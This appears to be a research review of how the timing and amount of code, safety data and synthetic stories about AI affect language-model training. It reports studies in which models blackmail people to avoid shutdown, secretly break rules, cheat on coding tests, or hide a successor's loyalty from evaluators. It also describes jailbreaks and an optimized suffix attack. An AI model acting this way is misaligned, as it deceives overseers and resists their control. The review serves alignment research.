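The falling learning rate would produce much the same results as a loss of plasticity. By 105 billion tokens the rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak, and from there to the end it averaged about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For the model that received code from the start of the decay, the average was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The early model in the first timing experiment therefore trained on five times as much code at fourteen times the average learning rate. The mathematical analysis cannot separate the two explanations either, because it represents plasticity as a factor that multiplies each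 update and never increases, and a falling learning rate is also such a factor.

Raising the learning rate again (re-warming) could help a model learn from data added late if the rate had fallen too low, but perhaps not if the model had lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. Gupta and colleagues found no loss of plasticity in their 410-million-parameter model.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varies when the learning rate begins to fall while keeping the number of tokens and the start time of the mid-training data fixed, so differences in loss come from the learning-rate schedule. The loss on the mid-training data was lowest when the rate stayed high through most of the mid-training stage and fell only near the end.

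*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Raising the share of curated data over the last 10% of training gave the best score when a warmup-stable-decay schedule kept the learning rate high until then. Under a cosine schedule, the same change gave a slightly lower score than keeping the mixture constant. The developers suspect that the model needs time to adapt to a new mixture and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. This could also explain why 80% code did worse than 10% at 105 billion tokens. Both models had the same learning rates, and the worse one had seen eight times as much code.

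The opposite control fixes the amount of specialized data and varies when the model sees it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) does this with 610-million-parameter models under several learning-rate schedules. The paper measures a finished model's loss on the batches it saw at each training step, and predicts that good data will help most where that loss is lowest. The best position depended on the schedule and was not always the end of training. Fixing the amount of data removes the difference in token counts, but the learning rate still differs between positions.

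### Changing the order at a constant learning rate

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) removed the learning-rate confound by holding the rate constant at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ after a short warm-up. Their models had 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, each trained on either English or one other kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). The second half was the same in both cases, with three batches of English for every batch of the other text.

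At all three sizes, models that began with the other text ended with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias, meaning that early data impairs the learning of later data. But some of the gap probably comes from the amount of English, since the English-first models spent 87.5% of their training on English and the others only 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge, but the 1B models saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, and more English would normally improve a model of that size.

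The evidence that size protects against primacy bias comes mainly from small image classifiers. The networks first learned to match real images to random labels, then trained four times as long on a mixture dominated by the correct task. Narrow networks never caught up with networks that had trained on the correct task from the start, but wide networks almost did. The hidden units most active on the random labels overlapped more with those later used for the correct task in narrow networks than in wide ones.

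The narrow networks had also largely lost the random labels by the end, so the early training still impaired later learning after the behaviour it taught had mostly disappeared. Testing only for the old behaviour would have missed that effect. In the language models, the gap remained at every size, but Harwani and Zheng gave larger models more data, so those runs don't show the effect of increasing model size while keeping the amount of text fixed.

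Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, replaces 30% of training batches with samples from a tenth of the data planned for later. In the 1B models, it lowered both the English loss and the average loss over the two kinds of text. It also raised the share of English batches from 37.5% to about 56%, so the improvement on English may again come partly from training on more English text.

One of their follow-up tests is closer to Liu and colleagues' code experiments. They trained 100-million-parameter models on English first and then only on code or only on mathematics. Showing the models some of the code or mathematics early made little difference to the final loss on it, although early exposure did help with German and Finnish. Early code therefore offered almost no advantage over late code when the learning rate was constant and the late stage was long and contained only code. This supports the learning-rate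 explanation, but the test measured loss before fine-tuning, so it may have missed a benefit that appears only after fine-tuning.

Early exposure can still help if a developer has only a little specialized text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) finds that making such text 1% to 5% of pretraining data, then fine-tuning on it, works better than saving it all for fine-tuning, even if the developer replays general data during fine-tuning. A small collection has to repeat many times to fill even that share. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), models tolerated the most repetition when the learning rate stayed constant, and less the earlier it began to fall.

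### Mid-training and reinforcement learning in larger models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) worked with released models, so they could not vary early pretraining. They trained seven models, with 3 billion to 24 billion weights, on about 27 billion more tokens of web text, conversations, mathematics, code and science. Average scores on three mathematics tests rose by 17 to 41 points. In the 8-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, the average rose from 9.0 to 48.8, and the average on two coding tests rose from 2.1 to 10.6.

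A 3-billion-parameter Granite model gained 14 points in mathematics from the first 10.5 billion tokens of this data and only two more from the next 21 billion, while its coding score fell slightly. Large differences in token count may therefore matter less than they seem to, at least once a model has trained on several billion tokens of the new data.

General ability mostly held up. Granite-3.3's average on a set of general benchmarks stayed near 66, although its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, fell by about five points. But the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small lost more than five points on the general average.

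The largest loss was in handling long texts, because mid-training used sequences of only about 8,000 tokens. Granite-3.3's score at finding information in inputs of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5 after training on a mathematics and code mixture. A thousand steps on long sequences raised it to 38.4, or to 42.2 if the weights were first averaged with a small share of the original model's. The quick recovery suggests that some of the ability had survived, but Runwal and colleagues had no control model that had never had the ability, so they cannot measure how much faster relearning was than learning it for the first time.

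They also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for science data left out of mid-training. They included science data in mid-training, in reinforcement learning, in both or in neither, and measured accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

| Model | No science | Science in reinforcement learning only | Science in mid-training only | Science in both |
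|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 23.1% | 24.8% | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 35.5% | 35.7% | 52.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.1% | 28.3% | 40.9% | 41.8% |

Adding science data in mid-training raised the final score by 11 to 17 points, while adding it only in reinforcement learning raised the score by less than two. But the stages differ in much more than timing. Mid-training trained the models on worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded their own correct answers, so it had few answers to reward where a model almost never succeeded. In Granite-3.3, reinforcement learning also changed the weights about 580 times less than mid-training did.

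Reinforcement learning applied directly to the original models gave much weaker results, but the choice of problems put those models at a disadvantage. For mathematics, Runwal and colleagues kept problems that the mid-trained Granite-3.3 solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A weaker model would solve many of these so rarely that it would get almost no reward to learn from.

One experiment seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Runwal and colleagues applied the same mid-training recipe to the 3-billion-parameter Granite model at three points in its development. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 65.9% from the earliest point, 61.7% from the next and 77.4% after the model had learned to handle long texts. The amount of specialized data was the same each time, but the model had already received more training at the later starting points. Liu and colleagues instead fixed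 the total at 128 billion tokens, so a later start meant less training on code. As Runwal and colleagues acknowledge, the last version may have been a better model to begin with.

### Can fine-tuning close the gaps?

If an unbalanced mixture leaves a model weak in some area, a developer can try to correct it in fine-tuning. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base with five kinds of rule-based puzzle, including ciphers, invented arithmetic operations and counterfactual questions. They mid-trained the model on 24 mixtures of the five, with about 1.5 billion tokens and five random seeds for each, and added six more mixtures as a check. The model did best on each kind of puzzle when that kind made up a moderate share of the mixture, between 10% and 40%. Raising one share lowers the others, so these five optima do not by themselves determine the best overall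 mixture.

Xu and Zheng then fine-tuned all 24 models on extra data for their weak areas. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average, but none of the 240 gaps between pairs of puzzle types within a model narrowed by as much as five points. Fine-tuning every model on the same balanced data did no better.

That result is weaker evidence about mid-training than it appears. Before any mid-training, the base model scored 83.6% on counterfactual questions and 3.6% on constraint puzzles, so many of the gaps did not come from the mixture. Also, the rule for allocating extra data could narrow a gap by at most about seven points. Comparing the same puzzle type across mixtures is more informative. The spread on invented operations was 44.7 points before the correction and 42.5 after, so this fine-tuning did leave most of the mixture's effect in place.

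The fine-tuning in their full training pipeline had a much larger effect. One mixture contained no operations or counterfactual puzzles, and another gave each puzzle type 20%. After mid-training, the two models scored 36.6% and 56.3% overall, respectively. After identical fine-tuning, both scored 64.8%, and a model that had skipped mid-training scored 64.1%. On operations, the model that had seen none in mid-training rose from 33.2% to 94.0%, overtaking the balanced model's 86.0%, but it finished 13 points behind on logic. This fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times that of mid-training, which gave the late correction an advantage over code added at the end of a cosine schedule, when the learning rate is low.

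## Adding safety data early or late

Safety data is text that developers choose, write or label to make a model's output less harmful. Several experiments have found advantages to adding it early, but most of them, like the experiments with code, changed the amount of data as well as the timing.

### Two earlier experiments

*Pythia* (2023) tested the effect of replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones late in training. The developers restored models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights from checkpoints with 7% of training (21 billion tokens) left. They then finished training on the original text in the original order, with only the pronouns changed. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also tried changing the pronouns in the last 21% (63 billion tokens).

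Stereotyped choices became less common at every model size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model prefers the stereotyped pronoun for a person with a given occupation. The 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Gender bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probability of a stereotyping sentence with that of a less stereotyping version. It fell most in the larger models, which had started out more biased.

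CrowS-Pairs is an unreliable measure for these models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a gender score of 57.8% for a Pythia model with one billion weights before any training, where 50% would mean no preference. On pairs about sexual orientation, the untrained model scored 21.5%, which is too far from 50% to be chance. Random weights contain no stereotypes, so features of the sentences, such as length, must affect the score. The WinoBias result is therefore better evidence.

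In the model with 6.9 billion weights, changing the last 7% of training was enough to reverse a preference that had formed over the first 93%. It is unclear whether this removed the preference, because the developers did not then train the altered models on ordinary text and measure how long the stereotype took to return. The 21% run does not isolate the effect of timing, because it also used three times as much altered text.

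*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared correcting a model throughout the training run with correcting it near the end. The researchers trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a style guide. Automatic scorers, rather than people, supplied the preferences. The method that worked best overall, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of training text according to its score. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers began each generation with the "good" marker.

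The late versions started from ordinary checkpoints at 50% and 90% of training and added feedback for the remaining text. The model trained with markers throughout produced about one item of personal information per 770 characters. The best model with feedback only in the second half produced one per 560, and the best with feedback only in the last tenth produced one per 430. The model with markers throughout also resisted attack better. Another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out personal information, and it needed ten rounds to bring this model to the level that a late one reached after one round.

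The late models' learning-rate schedules started afresh, and Korbak and colleagues searched for the best rate in each case, so a rate that had already decayed cannot explain the gap. The quantity of feedback, which they connect to alignment, might explain it. The early model had markers on twice as much text as one late model and ten times as much as the other.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

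Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed a broader set of interventions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text with middling scores, keeping the facts but explaining the danger or the context. In one example, a page displaying postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. A language model also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons. The team then had those dialogues rewritten as educational articles about ethics.

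Maini and colleagues also inserted a tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random points in harmful text. It took up 5% of positions there and never appeared in safe text. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will predict the tag with a probability of

P(tag next) ≈ 0.05 × P(the text so far is harmful)

A tag probability of 4% therefore corresponds to an 80% chance that the text is harmful, and one of 0.1% to a 2% chance.

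SafeBeam uses these predictions during generation. Ordinary beam search develops several candidate texts in parallel, extends each with likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. SafeBeam first computes the probability that the tag would come next after each extended candidate. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable texts from the rest. Because this cut depends only on how the candidates rank, SafeBeam always discards half of them, whether all are harmless or all are harmful.

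Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. They measured it after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math problems unrelated to safety.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
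| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Instruction tuning had evidently suppressed harmful compliance in the standard model, since a little training on mathematics brought it back to 88% of its original rate. In the safety-pretrained model, compliance returned to about 80% of its original rate. These ratios are rough because the first test used a different style of prompt, but they suggest that safety pretraining mainly lowered the level that compliance returned to, and did less to prevent the return.

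Filtering alone didn't help. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a model trained only on text with a score of 0 had an attack success rate of 43.8%, five points higher than the model trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rate fell to 33.6% with the addition of the rewritten text, 25.1% with the refusals and 23.0% with the ethics articles.

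They also compared tags in pretraining with tags introduced only during instruction tuning. The rates after GSM8K were about 8% with tags in pretraining and 30% with tags only in instruction tuning. The 8% matches the result for all the interventions together, while the other model had standard pretraining, so the difference probably reflects the rewritten text and refusals as well as the timing of the tags.

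### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues used the same datasets but varied when the safety interventions began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the interventions at the beginning, after 120 billion tokens (20%) or after 360 billion (60%). Until the interventions began, the models in the two later groups trained only on safe text. Another model trained only on safe text throughout. Every model then received the same instruction tuning and one pass over GSM8K.

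The best start depended on how the researchers generated text:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 20% | 0% |
| Optimized attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the optimized attack, an algorithm spent 500 steps searching for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, would make the model begin its answer with "Sure".

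After instruction tuning, all the attack success rates were below about 7%, so the choice of when to start could change them by only a few points. The clearest differences appeared after GSM8K. Starting early did not make the models less useful. With earlier starts, general benchmark scores and compliance with harmless requests under ordinary sampling were both slightly better on average. With SafeBeam, models that started early refused slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

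According to the abstract of the first version, earlier interventions generally give more robust models. The more cautious conclusion in the revised discussion is that the best timing depends on the setting, which fits the results better. Even that may be too strong for the smaller gaps, because the error bands for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling, apparently with one pretraining run per start time. They don't include the variation between pretraining seeds that Chang and colleagues found in safety behaviour.

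### Cleaner separation, different behaviour

Sam and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations distinguish safe from harmful text. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web documents, then tested it on other documents. They evaluated each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe document a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

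The probe did better the earlier the interventions began, particularly in models trained with tags, but the differences were modest. In the middle layer of the base models, its AUC was between about 0.66 and 0.71 for every start time, with or without tags. The probe separated the two kinds of text better in the final layer, which Sam and colleagues used for their main result.

Cleaner separation didn't produce safer behaviour by itself. A developer who used the probe to choose among these models would pick the one that started at 0%, but a model that started at 20% or 60% was usually the safest under ordinary sampling.

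The two rankings can differ because ordinary sampling doesn't use the model's estimate of harm. SafeBeam uses it through the tag, and with SafeBeam the 0% start usually did best. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes another way to use such an estimate, in which the model writes safety reflections as it generates. Models with reflections in both pretraining and post-training recognized over ten percentage points more of the unsafe responses than models with reflections only in post-training, and fewer attacks on them succeeded, but they had also trained on more reflections.

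The optimized attack is an exception, since SafeBeam worked better against it when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through training. Good separation on ordinary web pages evidently does not guarantee good steering on a prompt designed to defeat the model.

The probe is also not fully independent of the training data, because its labels come from the same kind of safety score that determined where the tags went. A model that has predicted tags for 600 billion tokens has had more training on nearly the same classification task than one that started 360 billion tokens later.

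### Timing or amount?

Sam and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each generation method. They suggest that with SafeBeam, training on tags for longer makes the model's tag predictions more reliable. With ordinary sampling, a model may need to learn language and general knowledge first, because safety data at the very beginning could interfere with basic learning and teach the model only shallow rules.

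Their other results give the second explanation little support. If early safety data interfered with basic learning, it should lower general ability, but the models that got it early scored slightly higher on the benchmarks. Besides delaying the safety data, a late start gave the model a period of training on only safe text, which the 0% model never had. The benefit could come from that text rather than from the model being more ready to learn about safety.

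The larger problem is the amount. If N is the total number of tokens, t the fraction of training before the interventions begin, and s the share of safety data in the mixture after that, the model sees

A = s · N · (1 − t)

tokens of safety data. Starting at 20% therefore gives a model 80% as much as starting at 0%, and starting at 60% gives it 40% as much.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their main effects are not monotonic, meaning that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This rules out the simplest explanation based on amount, that more is always better. But with s and N fixed, each start time gives exactly one amount, since t = 1 − A/(sN), so any curve of safety against start time can be redrawn as a curve of safety against amount. If the ideal amount lay between 240 and 480 billion tokens of the safety mixture, starting at 20% and starting at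 60% could both produce safer models than starting at 0%, even if timing had no effect.

An intermediate amount of exposure could plausibly work best. When Maini and colleagues inserted tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. The experiment varied tag density, not length of exposure, but it shows that adding more of a safety signal can raise the attack success rate in this same setup.

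The reply doesn't work for SafeBeam on ordinary harmful requests or for the probe, where the model with the most safety data did best. These are the results that favour starting at the very beginning, but we would also expect them if models simply became safer with more safety data.

A matched experiment would fix the total amount of safety data and vary when the model sees it. The model that starts at 60% of training gets 240 billion tokens of the safety mixture at the end. A second model could get the same 240 billion at the beginning, followed by safe text, and a third could get them spread evenly through the run. All three should see the same documents, safety data and otherwise, the same number of times. The learning rate should stay constant until every model has finished the varied part, because otherwise late data gets smaller updates, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with code.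 All three would then need the same final stage, so that the model with the most recent safety data had no advantage.

The comparison also needs several seeds. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs used 32 GPUs for six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, so three arrangements with three seeds each would take about 45,000 GPU-hours.

### A comparison with matched data

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to this design. They wrote a constitution describing the values they wanted and had a language model add short first-person reflections on those values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. One model trained on them throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same reflections only in the cooldown at the end, with the annotated documents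 repeated as context but not contributing to the loss. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens, and both then received the same post-training.

The benefit of starting early depended on the trait. For 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one and scored 14 points higher on hard questions about the constitution. The late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. That result broadly agrees with Sam and colleagues' finding that, under ordinary sampling, starting at 0% did not protect best against harmful requests.

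With 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage was only about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hard questions. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that small experiments underestimate the value of starting early. But two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger model also had more training for its size. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), documents about AI behaviour changed base models most when added late.

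The early and late models still differed in more than timing. The late model received its reflections in a concentrated block while the learning rate was falling, whereas the early model received them thinly spread, mostly before the fall. Low learning rates could have weakened the late model's values, although it still resisted jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues also measured the values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

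The early model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on whether the post-training answers expressed the same values in the same first-person style as the reflections. When Minder and colleagues instead used the datasets' original answers to the same prompts, most of the gain disappeared. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without reflections never cited it. So the early model had retained some effect of the pretraining data, which later training could bring out or leave unused. They did not run this test on the late model, which leaves open whether early reflections survive better than late ones.

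Finally, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse on values, but the early model stayed ahead. Starting early did not clearly protect refusals. On one set of direct harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data kept attack success at about 2% for every model.

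## Documents about well-behaved AI, added late in training

The reflections that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining stated a model's values in the first person. Developers can also add ordinary-looking documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system behaves well.

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or escape human control. A language model trained on this text may behave in similar ways when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. In these experiments, an action is misaligned if it goes against the developers' intentions, such as lying to them or avoiding shutdown. Descriptions of good behaviour might have the opposite effect, and a developer could add them near the end of a training run without repeating the rest.

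### Stories about AI in the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They varied the text about AI to test the effects of showing it behaving well and behaving badly.

The test for misalignment consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model being tested is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the tested model's own values and hide this from evaluators.

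For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues generated documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. Each question had roughly 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which they held out to test whether the effect extends to new situations.

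One model trained on unfiltered text. A second trained on text from which a keyword filter had removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. A third trained on unfiltered text plus aligned stories, and a fourth on unfiltered text plus misaligned stories. For both of these models, the stories made up about 1% of the text throughout pretraining and mid-training.

Before any post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the questions with matching stories. The filtered model chose it 31% of the time, the model with misaligned stories 51%, and the model with aligned stories 9%. On the held-out questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. The aligned stories therefore affected behavior beyond the situations they described, while the misaligned ones did not.

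The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored the content of the options, since each question appeared with its two options in both orders. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position. Part of the fall from 45% to 9% may therefore reflect a model with no clear preference acquiring one, rather than a model losing a strong tendency to misbehave.

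The held-out questions came from different source texts, but they had the same format and covered similar dangers. Tice and colleagues also tried text that was less like the questions. They added 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction, rewritten to include a benevolent AI, to the mid-training of a filtered model. One example was a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction helped much less than the targeted stories. Much of it was plot and scenery, so the comparison does not show whether it helped less because less of the text was relevant or because it was less like the questions.

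### Three insertion points

For their main timing comparison, Tice and colleagues also added the stories to unfiltered models only during mid-training, or only during a further 1 billion tokens of training afterward. Each late version used about 500 million tokens of stories, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had them throughout. The final 1 billion tokens were half stories and half replayed mid-training data.

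All the models then went through the same post-training, first supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer can place before a conversation.

| Stories added | When | Base model: matching questions | Base model: held-out | After post-training: matching questions | After post-training: held-out |
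|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Aligned | Mid-training only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Aligned | Final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned | Mid-training only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| Misaligned | Final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

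Stories added later in training changed the base models' answers more, in whichever direction the stories pointed. After the final insertion, the base model was 44 points below the unfiltered one, and post-training reduced this gap to 20 points, or 45% of its original size. The model with stories throughout training kept 61% of its gap, and the model with stories only in mid-training kept 28%.

The final insertion used about a tenth of the synthetic data and still had a rate of 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for stories throughout. The two-point difference is too small to rank them. The standard errors are 0.7 and 1.5 points, and they cover only changes in the wording and order of the prompts, because the team could afford only one training run per condition. In a parallel set of models trained on filtered text, the final insertion did better than stories throughout, at 11.9% compared with 15.6%.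 When a system prompt told those models that they were AI assistants, stories throughout did better.

A more consistent difference is that adding the stories in the final stage worked better than adding them only in mid-training, with either filtered or unfiltered text, although both used the same amount of synthetic data. The stories made up half of the text in the final stage and 1% in mid-training, and those added in the final stage were also more recent when post-training began. The experiment cannot separate the effects of concentration and recency. The learning rate does not explain the difference. It rose to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, three quarters of the pretraining peak, at the start of each stage and then fell to zero along a cosine, so the stories had about the same average learning rate in both.

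Whichever version is slightly better, late insertion lets a developer try many sets of documents on one finished base model. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, while the last 1 billion tokens took under 240 steps. General ability fell slightly, with average benchmark scores two points lower for either late insertion and four points lower for stories throughout training.

### Misaligned stories and a better-behaved model

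Of the four original base models, the one trained on stories about misaligned AI throughout pretraining had the highest misalignment rate. After post-training, its rate on the matching questions was 26.9%, eight percentage points below the unfiltered model's. The models that received the same kind of stories late in training ended about ten points above the unfiltered model.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This would fit Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering out harmful text did not by itself make a model safer. A model that has learned to distinguish aligned from misaligned conduct may need only a small change to favour one over the other. But this explanation does not account for the results of the late insertions, which also gave the model many examples of misaligned conduct, unless the model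 needs more data or more time to learn the distinction.

The unusual behaviour also began before post-training. The misalignment rate of the model trained with misaligned stories fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, although the share of misaligned stories in the text had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain this. The result comes from one run and could be peculiar to it, so developers would be unwise to add misaligned stories because of it.

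Tice and colleagues further fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models' misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels. This is a useful test of persistence, but a limited one for the aligned models. Their base versions had been less misaligned than their post-trained ones, so reverting to pretraining behaviour would have improved their scores. The aligned stories did not protect the models when the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful advice. All four original models developed emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad examples made their behaviour worse in unrelated areas.

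### A larger model with reasoning training

The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and the models were too weak for tests of long tasks or tool use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same stories on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

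The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. The third skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it might have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

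On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked as expected, with the aligned documents giving the best results and the misaligned ones the worst. The differences were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, perhaps partly because all three models chose the aligned action much more often, which left less room for them to differ. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

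The chat tests were less like the documents. One measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, one checked for deception in the model's replies to real ChatGPT conversations, and one gave the model a reason to blackmail someone. On five of the seven tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The model trained on documents about aligned AI did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the third model on every test.

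OpenAI tested the three models as agents, which act over several steps with tools. The tests included scenarios where the models could secretly break rules, and coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The models' average results across these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of the scenarios and worst on another.

The chat results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model copies the behaviour it has seen described, because documents about misaligned AI should then have made it behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment more salient to the model, which may then have learned good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. But the model without documents skipped the document-training stage, so the extra training alone might explain the difference. Training another version on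 340 million tokens about something else would show whether the subject mattered.

Tice's team found the results somewhat encouraging because the differences on questions close to the documents persisted through heavy reinforcement learning, documents improved several chat results, and the model with aligned documents did better on some of the agentic tests its documents resembled most. They accepted that the benefit did not extend to agentic tests in general, and that most of the effect seemed to come from salience rather than from a model adopting the character in the stories. They also noted that better documents might do more, since they had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrower question.

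The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they overlap on only one kind of test. There, both found that the documents changed the model's answers. The larger differences appeared in tests that Tice and colleagues never ran. The training also differed in several ways at once:

| | *Alignment Pretraining*, late insertions | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch | Similar in size to o4-mini |
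| Stories | About 500 million tokens, mixed with other text | About 340 million tokens, with no other text |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, including safety data | Reasoning, with reinforcement learning and no safety data |
| Answers | A choice between two actions | Written reasoning, then a choice, a reply or a series of actions |

Any of these could have reduced the effect. To find out which, a researcher could fork each of OpenAI's three models just before reasoning training, giving one branch the conversational post-training and the other the reasoning training. If the three models' chat and agentic results differed before the fork and converged only in the reasoning branch, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If they never differed, the documents had not affected chat or agentic behavior.

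### Gains that last and gains that fade

Documents can describe principles as well as incidents. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a study led by Desiree Cho, with Tice and Radmard among her co-authors. The study used Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave.

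Cho and her colleagues identified 40 values in the constitution and generated 394 million tokens of documents about them. They mixed these documents with ordinary high-quality data to mid-train a 120-billion-parameter model, and trained a control on the ordinary data alone. They tested the models after mid-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

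At all three points, the models trained on constitutional documents did better than the control on questions about the values in the documents and on new safety questions. They also resorted to blackmail less often in tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes dilemmas of this kind, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Their blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points below the control's after mid-training, 18.7 points below after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 points below after the mathematics training.

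Supervised fine-tuning made every model blackmail more often. The gap between the models trained on constitutional documents and the control hardly changed, so both must have worsened by about the same amount. The models trained on constitutional documents still blackmailed less often because they had started from a lower rate. The safety-pretrained models of Maini and colleagues similarly kept the advantage of a lower starting rate when harmful compliance returned.

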